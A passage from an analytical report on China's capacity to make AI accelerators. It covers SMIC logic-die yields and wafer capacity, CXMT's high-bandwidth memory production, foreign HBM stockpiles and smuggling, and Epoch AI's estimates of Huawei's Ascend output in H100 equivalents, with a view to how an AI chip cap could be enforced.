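| 910 series | about 30% | 2025 | Mizuho analyst, via Wccftech |

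None of these figures deserves much confidence. The Reuters and Financial Times figures at least come from people in the industry, and it's plausible that yields rose as SMIC gained experience. But those sources may have wanted the production line to look good. The Mizuho estimate appeared in a note about Nvidia, and Wccftech gives no method for it.

It's also unclear what the figures measure. Tom's Hardware notes that the Korean phrase could mean either that four in five dies are unusable or only that they have some defect, in which case Huawei could still sell many of them. In the worked example above, 18% of dies are perfect and 46% are usable, so the 20% and 50% figures for the 910B could describe the same wafers.

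The gap in the Reuters report between the 910B's 50% yield and the 910C's 20% is also odd because both chips use logic dies of the same size, so die area can't explain it. The 910C figure may count whole packages, each with two dies. If half of all dies work and Huawei pairs them without testing them first, both dies will work in 25% of packages. But a manufacturer would normally test first, so this is only a guess.

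If the figures do refer to perfect 665 mm² dies, a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per cm² and a 40% yield implies 0.14. Epoch AI's assumption about the phone chip is therefore close to the Reuters figure for the 910C and more pessimistic than the Financial Times figure, which would imply a 58% yield for a 400 mm² die.

DIGITIMES attributes the 40% figure to chips made on N+2. No comparable figure exists for N+3. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks for N+3, but teardowns can't measure yield because finished phones contain only dies that passed their tests. N+3 probably started with a lower yield than N+2 had reached by then, since it is newer and has layers that need more patterning steps.

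### Whether N+3 can make data-centre chips

N+3, China's densest process, would be irrelevant to a cap on AI chips if its yields were low enough. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) doesn't consider N+3 viable for AI chips. It expects low yields on data-centre dies, which are much larger than phone dies, because of the limits of DUV and because the process is new.

However, Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the logic dies of both the 950 and its successor, the 960, on N+3. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* also names N+3 as the process for the 950PR, the first version of the 950 to enter production. Neither source describes a teardown of a 950, which would be the best evidence. Even if the 950 turned out to use N+2, TechInsights could still be right about N+3.

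If Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware are right about the process, much of the disagreement depends on which dies count as large and what counts as viable. TechInsights' public summary gives neither a die size nor a yield. Its argument is strongest for dies near the size limit, but the 950's dies are half that size. At 0.26 defects per cm², halving the die area raises the yield from 12% to 35%. TechInsights also says China may keep developing the process for national pride even if it fails commercially.

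It might not fail commercially either. Suppose that an N+3 wafer costs $20,000 and only 10% of 400 mm² dies work. Each good die then costs about $1,400 to make, and the two in a 950 cost $2,800. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory. Even at that yield, the logic dies would account for a modest part of the price. The other costs must be substantial, though, since the Financial Times reported that the Ascend line first became profitable when its yield reached nearly 40%.

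TechInsights may well be right that yields are low. Low yields mean that SMIC uses more wafers and more scanner time for each working chip, but they don't make N+3 unusable for AI chips.

Huawei wants the 960 to perform twice as well as the 950 on the same process, which probably requires more silicon in each package. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer provides enough good dies for about 17 packages with three 400 mm² dies, but only 9 with two 600 mm² dies, although both designs have the same total die area. Huawei will therefore probably add dies rather than enlarge them, as long as its packaging partners can assemble the more complicated chips reliably.

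Stacking logic dies is riskier. If a defect in either die ruins the stack, a pair of 400 mm² dies has the same 12% yield as a single 800 mm² die. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to stack logic in its AI chips until 2030. Huawei has started by stacking logic in phone chips, whose small dies make failures less common.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and denser chips at 45,000 wafer starts per month (wspm) at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these numbers conservative.

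In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's entire output of such chips much lower, at fewer than 20,000 wafers, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Part of the gap may come from comparing output with capacity, since a new line takes time to fill. The estimates may also define the category differently. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 wspm in 2025 for everything at 22 nm and below, which includes Patel and colleagues' figure of 45,000. If that range is right, their estimate probably includes some older processes. A reasonable range for 7 nm-class capacity at the start of 2026 is therefore 20,000 to 45,000 wspm.

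Nikkei's sources said China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one or two years, and some mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. SMIC's recent growth suggests these targets are ambitious. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports that SMIC's total monthly capacity rose from 1.097 million to 1.117 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026. SMIC counts in 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the 12-inch (300 mm) wafers used for advanced chips. In 12-inch terms, the total is about 496,000 a month and the increase about 9,000. AnySilicon reports a similar increase of 8,000 for the second quarter.

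Those additions cover all of SMIC's 12-inch processes. The forecast by Patel and colleagues requires 4,000 to 5,000 new advanced wafer starts per month each quarter, around half of what SMIC is adding, so it looks achievable. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 wafer starts per month in two years would require adding 10,000 each quarter, more than SMIC now adds in total. SMIC would have to expand much faster, or other companies would have to build much of the new capacity. SMIC's capital spending shows no clear sign of speeding up yet. It fell from $1.83 billion in the second quarter to $1.09 billion in the third, according to 世界新聞網's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. But one quarter is weak evidence, because companies often buy equipment in large batches.

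SMIC has little idle capacity to convert. Its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Global Times reports that co-CEO Zhao Haijun said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028. These figures and forecasts cover all kinds of chips, and the AI-related products Zhao mentioned were power, memory and controller chips. SMIC earns an average of only about $1,000 per 8-inch equivalent wafer, which shows that much of its business is in older processes.

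Ascend dies compete with other products for capacity on SMIC's advanced lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see the shortage of this capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Patel and colleagues suggest that Huawei could free some of it by making fewer phone chips, since China would still have phones from Oppo and Xiaomi, which can have their chips made at TSMC. Smartphones did fall from 21.5% to 14.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue in a year, but SMIC doesn't say which processes that involved.

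### Huawei's fabs and Hua Hong

Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues say that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, the fourth most of any company, after spending almost nothing in 2022. They cite reports that its fabs could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware mentions two dedicated plants with unclear ownership, which could exceed the current output of comparable SMIC lines once fully operational.

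It isn't clear that Huawei's own fabs have begun mass-producing AI dies. In September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, Huawei still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume production. TrendForce's summary of the Nikkei report describes one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. Neither description amounts to mass production. Huawei's fabs could matter a great deal by 2028, but it would be a mistake to add their planned capacity to SMIC's current capacity.

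Hua Hong, a foundry that previously made only older kinds of chips, is entering the advanced-chip market with SMIC's help. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong and its affiliate Huali because the government told it to. Feng reports in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* that Hua Hong finished buying Huali in the third quarter of 2026. Hua Hong's chairman still describes its business as microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips, so any 7 nm-class production is probably small.

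A licence saves Hua Hong years of development, but it doesn't provide scanners, and each new fab has to find and fix its own sources of defects. Spreading the process therefore won't raise output much at first, but it makes China's production harder to stop. Ahmad and Wagner point out that sanctions on SMIC alone become less effective once other companies know how to make the same chips.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

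JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes about three months for similar processes. The longer production time delays the first chips from new capacity, but it doesn't reduce output once a line is running steadily, since a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month also finishes about 20,000 a month. The Ascends that Huawei receives during 2026 started as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026, so capacity that SMIC adds late in 2026 produces no finished chips until 2027.

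A long cycle also slows yield improvement. If engineers change an early step, they may wait most of a year to see the effect on finished chips, although measurements along the way give them some warning. If China joined a treaty and SMIC agreed to start no more AI wafers, SMIC would still have up to eight months of production in progress, and inspectors would need a rule for what to do with those wafers.

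### From wafers to dies

The table shows how many good 400 mm² dies SMIC could make in a year at different wafer capacities if it used that capacity for nothing else. The low, middle and high yields come from the simple model, assuming that 50%, 70% or 85% of phone-sized dies work.

| Capacity used for AI dies | Low yield (13%) | Middle yield (35%) | High yield (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wspm | 5 million | 12 million | 21 million |
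| 45,000 wspm | 10 million | 27 million | 48 million |
| 60,000 wspm | 14 million | 36 million | 64 million |
| 80,000 wspm | 18 million | 48 million | 85 million |

Patel and colleagues likewise conclude that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. They think Huawei would need 20,000 wspm at most. (They write that this would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, working or not, so they presumably mean per year.)

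The middle column seems the best guess for N+3. The Financial Times figure for N+2 would point to the high column, but N+3 is newer, so its yield is probably lower. Disabling bad cores could raise the usable yield even in the low column, from 13% to as much as 44%, based on the same guess that cores take up 60% of the die.

Yield improvements would be difficult for other countries to detect. Moving from the middle column to the high column raises output by about three-quarters without a new building or an imported scanner, so neither satellite images nor trade records would show it. Governments outside China could estimate SMIC's wafer capacity fairly well and still be very wrong about how many working chips it produces.

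Huawei's current plans use only a small part of this potential. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, Huawei needs about 2.7 million good dies. Making them takes around 4,400 wspm at the middle yield and 11,800 at the low yield. Thirty million phone chips, a plausible number for Huawei, would take another 7,800 wspm at a 70% yield or 10,900 at 50%.

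At the middle yield, both products together need about 12,000 wspm, which is within even Nikkei's low estimate of China's output. At the low yield, they need nearly 23,000, which exceeds that estimate. SMIC can make more Ascend dies than Huawei plans to use in 2026 unless yields and capacity are both near the bottom of their ranges, though Huawei would still need to find enough memory to go with the dies.

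## China's supply of high-bandwidth memory

China has a greater shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its AI chips than of logic dies. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax export controls on HBM during trade talks in 2025, but didn't ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces ordinary memory in bulk without EUV. Turning that memory into HBM is much harder, and until 2026 Huawei got most of its HBM from abroad.

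### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. A processor normally reads DRAM chips across a circuit board, through a limited number of wires. An HBM stack sits so close to the processor that it can have 1,024 data lines. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, each line in HBM2, an early generation, carries up to 3.2 gigabits per second. A stack can therefore deliver about 410 gigabytes per second. Later generations (HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E) run the lines faster, and HBM4 doubles the number of lines.

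The fab makes DRAM dies on a wafer in the usual way. It also etches narrow holes deep into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). It then glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds down the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick and the copper shows through. After testing the dies and cutting them apart, the manufacturer stacks them on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.

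HBM manufacturers lose output at two stages. Some DRAM dies fail their tests before stacking, and some stacks fail even though every die in them was good. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) puts CXMT's yields for eight-die HBM3 stacks at roughly 35% for the dies and 70% for the stacking, or about 25% combined. The die yield is low partly because HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter requirements. Stacking fails when thin dies crack or warp, or when the bonds between them are faulty.

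Manufacturers need to test the dies before stacking them. If only 35% of dies work, about one in 4,400 stacks of eight untested dies would contain only working dies.

Bonding losses compound in the same way. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70% yield for 8-high stacks means that each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. The yield would then fall to 59% for 12-high stacks and 49% for 16-high ones. Each failed 12-high stack also wastes 12 good dies instead of eight, so a given supply of good dies provides 16% less memory in 12-high stacks than in 8-high ones. The real penalty is probably larger, because Wang and colleagues expect cracking, warping and heat to get worse in taller stacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), even SK Hynix, the market leader, told investors that making shorter stacks was a way to get more stacks from the same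 capacity.

### Why CXMT can do this without EUV

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process called G4, which is comparable to the industry's 1z. TechInsights measured a smallest half-pitch of 14.8 nm on G4, or a pitch of about 30 nm. That is too tight for double patterning with immersion DUV, but quadruple patterning can easily produce it. CXMT says its next process, G5, has a half-pitch of 11.95 nm, also with quadruple patterning. Its pitch of about 24 nm approaches quadruple patterning's theoretical limit of 19 nm.

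HBM3 doesn't need a finer process. It differs from ordinary DRAM in its wide interface and stacking, and the leading manufacturers often use older, established DRAM processes for HBM2E and HBM3. Wang and colleagues think CXMT can also run its G5 process without EUV, as Micron did with its equivalent, although the added difficulty will lower yields.

CXMT announced in September 2026 that it was mass-producing phone memory on G5, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). By about the start of December it was ramping up 32-gigabit dies for servers, which eTeknix expects are also made on G5 (*CXMT Begins Mass Production of 32 GB DDR5 Memory*). These products show that the lack of EUV hasn't stopped CXMT's progress in printing memory, but because they are all ordinary DRAM, they are little evidence of how well it can stack memory.

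CXMT may also be able to make DRAM denser without printing finer lines. It has tested prototypes of a new cell layout that could take up a third less area. The bank Nomura estimates that volume production will come in 2027 or 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Micron has left this layout out of its plans because it thinks the capacitors, which store the charge, are the real obstacle.

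### How much capacity goes to HBM

Wang and colleagues estimate how many of CXMT's wafers go to HBM. All figures are for the end of the year.

| Year | Total capacity (wspm) | Allotted to HBM (wspm) | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The forecast for total capacity looks reasonable, and Morgan Stanley also expects about 500,000 wafer starts per month by 2028. The HBM forecast is much less certain because it depends on what the Chinese government tells CXMT to do. An ordinary DRAM wafer holds more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer and currently earns higher margins. CXMT made a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan ($8.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and its prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues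 assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway.

CXMT appears to be preparing to produce HBM. It is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package the memory, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, this capacity matches Wang and colleagues' estimate. If a unit is a finished stack, the plant could supply fewer than 100,000 accelerators a year.

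The only other Chinese company with a reported HBM line is XMC, a Wuhan foundry that belonged to the flash-memory maker YMTC until July 2026. XMC began building a line for 3,000 wafer starts per month in early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line has produced anything. Epoch AI models XMC's output as a tenth of CXMT's.

### What CXMT is shipping

According to 조's *중국 CXMT 맹추격, 올해 HBM3·내년 HBM3E 양산 목표*, CXMT was mass-producing only HBM2, in 4-high stacks, in April 2026. It planned to add 8-high HBM3 in 2026 and 12-high HBM3E in 2027. In June, Wang and colleagues said CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of 8-high HBM3 and might skip to HBM3E.

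At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers* reported that two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, had received some to test and would use it in products in 2027 if the tests went well. None of the three companies confirmed the trials or announced that the memory had passed. An analyst at Counterpoint Research called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale".

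In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that limited production would begin within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The yield is close to Wang and colleagues' estimate of 25% for HBM3, although they had expected a lower yield for HBM3E. One possible explanation is that CXMT's "HBM3E" isn't much harder to make than HBM3.

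By late November, CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and HBM3E samples to several designers, but Tom's Hardware concluded that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. That seems to conflict with the earlier reports that CXMT has mass-produced HBM2 since 2024, unless the volumes were tiny. In any case, HBM2 is too slow for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which needs 4 terabytes per second from four stacks. With 1,024 lines per stack, each line must carry about 7.8 gigabits per second, more than twice HBM2's maximum.

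Huawei might know of HBM supply that outsiders don't. It sells chips with what it describes as its own HBM and doesn't say who makes it. In September it moved up the launch of the 960DT, the 950DT's successor, by three quarters to early 2027, which suggests that it expects to have some memory for the chip. But the launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei will be able to make. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production, which suggests that the shortage is real.

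### From wafers to accelerators

The table converts CXMT's wafers into finished 950DTs for 2026. The timing, Huawei's share, the number of stacks per chip and the 80% packaging yield come from Epoch AI. The memory yields come from Wang and colleagues. The die area is a guess based on other manufacturers' HBM dies.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers for 2026 chips | 30,000 a month for a year, divided by four | 90,000 |
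| Wafers for Huawei | 75% of CXMT's, plus 9,000 from XMC | 76,500 |
| DRAM dies | 120 mm² each, 528 per wafer | 40.4 million |
| Good dies | 35% | 14.1 million |
| Assembled stacks | Eight dies each | 1.77 million |
| Good stacks | 70% | 1.24 million |
| Sets of memory | Four stacks per accelerator | 309,000 |
| Working accelerators | 80% | 247,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wspm only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. It says these assumptions together reduce its estimate by a factor of four, which is why the first row divides by four.

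The result is close to Epoch AI's median of 240,000, but the agreement is partly coincidence. The investment bank Macquarie estimates that CXMT gets about 65% as much ordinary memory from a wafer as the leading processes do, so its HBM dies may well be larger than 120 mm². At 160 mm², the same calculation gives 182,000 accelerators. If CXMT instead reached SK Hynix's overall yield of 70%, the same wafers would be enough for about 700,000.

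Both estimates look optimistic for 2026. Because of the five-month delay, wafers for this year's chips had to be started by July, but in April CXMT was still mass-producing only HBM2, which the 950DT can't use. The number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM is therefore probably well below 240,000. The calculation is a better guide to what CXMT could supply once it can make HBM3-class memory reliably. Patel and colleagues' 2025 forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026 also looks too high, because the wafers in the table would give about 1.5 million even if all of them became HBM3.

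The calculation also shows why memory is scarcer than logic. One HBM wafer provides enough good stacks for about four 950DTs, while one SMIC wafer, at the middle yield for N+3, provides enough logic dies for 25. Matching one SMIC wafer therefore takes about six HBM wafers.

CXMT's wafer capacity is nearly six times SMIC's advanced capacity, even by Patel and colleagues' estimate, the higher of the two for SMIC, but CXMT uses most of its wafers for products other than HBM. If the government ordered it to put half of its 350,000 wspm into HBM, it would produce about 34 million stacks a year at today's poor yields, enough for nearly 7 million 950DTs. Patel and colleagues likewise think China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers. China would have much less memory for phones and computers, but a government that treated AI chips as a strategic priority might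 accept that.

CXMT couldn't quickly convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. In September 2025 it hadn't yet installed the equipment to do so, and it would also need many more stacking machines. Patel and colleagues think well-designed sanctions could greatly slow the conversion. So in the long run, equipment and experience with stacking limit China's HBM supply more than the number of DRAM wafers does. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's supplies to shrink even without an emergency order. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028.

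### Foreign HBM

Most Ascends made in 2026 don't depend on CXMT's HBM. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates of where their memory comes from, and what would probably happen to each source if the countries that supply HBM enforced a cap.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | Under an enforced cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | Continues |
| Foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | Ends when used up |
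| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | Continues while the factories can run |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | Depends on enforcement |

China built its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory just before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the rules' announcement and the compliance deadline.

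Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei, or about 166 million GB at 16 GB per stack. Huawei then made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Making these chips used about 122 million GB if a fifth of the packages failed. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table. Epoch AI models the stockpile as fully used up in 2026. Huawei couldn't have used it for the 950DT, which needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB.

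A cap would not remove memory that a holdout already owns, and a state might stockpile again before one was agreed. Countries would take much longer than a month to negotiate a treaty and could hardly do it in secret, so a holdout would have warning and time to buy. Existing controls stop China from buying HBM openly in the meantime, but Washington could relax them in a trade deal, and other potential holdouts face fewer restrictions. Unless suppliers limited sales before a cap was agreed, a holdout could start with several years' worth of memory.

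Smuggling is harder to measure. According to Wang and colleagues, some HBM reaches China through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. Some arrives inside partly assembled modules that exporters may legally ship, and Chinese companies then remove the memory and put it in their own chips. Patel and colleagues reported that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday had supplied non-functional chips containing HBM, and believed that the practice stopped after their report.

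Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips is based on those two companies' monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats any revenue above the normal level as smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative. Reuters's sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, in which case the same money would buy less memory.

A cap's effect on smuggling would depend on whether it limits HBM as well as AI chips. HBM is now so scarce that manufacturers can legally sell everything they make, so they have little reason to risk breaking the rules. If a cap cut production of AI chips but not HBM, manufacturers would have memory they couldn't sell. Samsung was in that position in 2024, after it failed to win orders from Western AI chip designers, and it sold to China instead. Inspectors would therefore need to track HBM stacks as well as finished chips.

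### Doing without HBM

The 950PR, the other version of the 950, avoids the shortage. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its memory delivers only 1.6 terabytes per second. Epoch AI thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, because an image that appears to show the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. However, Tom's Hardware lists a card built around the 950PR with 112 GB of HBM.

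Epoch AI is probably right. At CXMT's yields, 750,000 chips with 112 GB of HBM each would need more than 200,000 HBM wafers, over twice as many as CXMT and XMC could have supplied in time. If the chips used ordinary DRAM, they would need less than 3% of CXMT's capacity, even on cautious assumptions. A holdout with CXMT's factories would have practically unlimited ordinary DRAM, so logic dies or packaging would limit its output.

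The 950PR's slower memory makes it slower than the 950DT at some tasks. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the chip has to read from memory before it can calculate with them. Both versions of the 950 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, but to keep its logic busy, the 950PR has to do 625 operations for every byte it reads, while the 950DT has to do only 250.

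Whether a chip can do that depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it processes at once. Each 8-bit weight takes one byte and is used in two operations per token. When a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it can process thousands of tokens together, so it does thousands of operations per byte and the slower memory hardly matters. When it writes an answer, a stage called decode, it produces one token at a time and must reread the weights for each one. If each token requires reading 80 GB, a 950PR can write at most 20 tokens per second for each user, and a 950DT at most 50.

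The operator can serve many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for all of them. The 950PR needs at least 313 simultaneous users to keep its logic busy, and the 950DT needs 125. But the chip also has to read separate stored data for every conversation, and serving more users doesn't reduce the amount it reads for each one. In the worst case, a data centre needs 2.5 times as many 950PRs as 950DTs to write the same amount of text. Huawei deals with this by selling the 950PR for prefill and saving the scarce HBM for decode.

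Training involves both prefill-like processing and decode. In pretraining, a model learns from existing text, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together, as in prefill. Slower memory delays some steps, such as updating the weights, but most of the arithmetic can run at nearly full speed. Reinforcement learning also requires decode, because the model has to write long answers before the training process can score them. For this reason, Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models. They also consider it unsuitable for serving models to many users.

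That objection is much weaker for a holdout that mainly wants to pretrain a large model. It could do most of the pretraining on chips without HBM and save its few HBM chips for reinforcement learning. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 don't include more chips with slow memory, but it made those plans to compete with Nvidia and could change them if HBM stayed scarce. Allied control of HBM would therefore limit a holdout's ability to run models and do reinforcement learning more than its ability to pretrain.

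## How much computing power Huawei's Ascend chips provide

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with computing power equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. How much Huawei could make without foreign parts matters more for a cap. Past sales are a poor guide to that, because the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 relied on foreign memory and on logic dies from TSMC.

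### Chips shipped and the TSMC dies

The table's estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from Patel and colleagues, and its estimate for 2026 comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 800,000, almost the same as Patel and colleagues'.

| Year | Ascends | Logic dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910Bs | TSMC and SMIC | Foreign HBM |
| 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | TSMC and SMIC | Foreign HBM |
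| 2026 | 1.5 million | SMIC for the 950; SMIC or TSMC for the 910C | Half ordinary DRAM, a third foreign HBM, the rest Chinese HBM |

In 2024, Huawei evaded export controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million logic dies. Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies to make them if a fifth of its packages failed, so TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend shipped in those two years. SMIC made some of the dies, so Huawei probably still had TSMC dies in stock at the start of 2026. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by the middle of the year.

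To replace these 2.9 million dies in a year, SMIC would need about 207,000 wafers, or 17,000 a month, assuming 14 good 665 mm² dies per wafer. That is most of the 20,000 wafers a month that Nikkei's sources gave as an upper limit for China's entire output of 7 nm-class and denser chips.

It isn't clear how many Ascend dies SMIC made in 2025, because Patel and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. They expected SMIC to make enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. But they also calculate that, even with unlimited HBM, TSMC's and SMIC's dies together would have been enough for only 1.175 million Ascends that year.

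Huawei's AI systems also contain other chips made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and server processors. If a cap ended that trade, SMIC would have to make them too, probably on some of the same lines as Ascend dies.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many finished chips Huawei can make with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it gets from each source, because it considers memory the scarcest input. For the 950PR, it uses Huawei's reported target of 750,000 units.

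It then converts chips to H100e by dividing their peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1.98 PFLOPS (petaflops, or 10^15 operations per second). The 910C has no hardware for this 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. The table applies this method to each group of chips. The 910C's speed is based on a Tom's Hardware figure of about 300 PFLOPS for a 384-chip cluster.

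| Chip and memory | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, ordinary DRAM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide 43% of the Ascend line's total computing power. Without them, Huawei's output would be equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Three-quarters of that computing power would come from 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to generating text.

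Epoch AI estimates that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output would be only 6% of Nvidia's. Some of the inputs to this estimate are weak. The 750,000 figure is a production target, and CXMT probably started making suitable HBM too late for Huawei to produce 240,000 950DTs. Huawei also expects its AI chip revenue to grow by about 60%, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips will grow by nearly 90%. That could mean Huawei will ship fewer than 1.5 million chips, or that the 950PR is cheaper than the 910C because it has less silicon and no HBM. However, Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship.

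These doubts don't change the overall picture much. If Huawei made half as many 950PRs as planned and no 950DTs with Chinese HBM, it would still produce about 570,000 H100e, or 2.5% of Nvidia's output.

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They disagree with Epoch AI less than it seems, because they thought Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. The main difference is the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total and doesn't need HBM.

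### Projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's projections cover three cases. They all treat HBM as the limit and assume that Huawei can get enough logic dies and packaging.

| Case | Huawei's output | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million H100e | CXMT puts 100,000 wspm into HBM by the end of the year; Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's |
| 2028, heavy smuggling | About 11 million H100e | Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers |
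| 2030, optimistic build-out | 12–18 million H100e | China reaches 2 million wspm of DRAM, with 30% for HBM; Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 |

The first case would give Huawei about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028. That figure leaves out chips with ordinary DRAM, so it isn't a ceiling on what China could make alone. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 already includes 379,000 H100e from such chips, and Huawei could keep making them.

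The figure also depends on how much memory Huawei puts in each chip. The Ascend 960, the main chip of 2028 in Epoch AI's model, has about 1 H100e of computing power and up to 288 GB of HBM. The 950DT of 2026 has 96 GB for half an H100e, so the 960 has about 50% more memory per H100e. If Huawei gave each 960 only 96 GB, the same HBM would supply about 3 million H100e. SMIC would need roughly 25,000 wspm to make the logic dies, assuming a 35% yield for dies of 400 mm² and the same computing power per die as in the 950. Companies would have to split large models across more chips, but a holdout might accept that.

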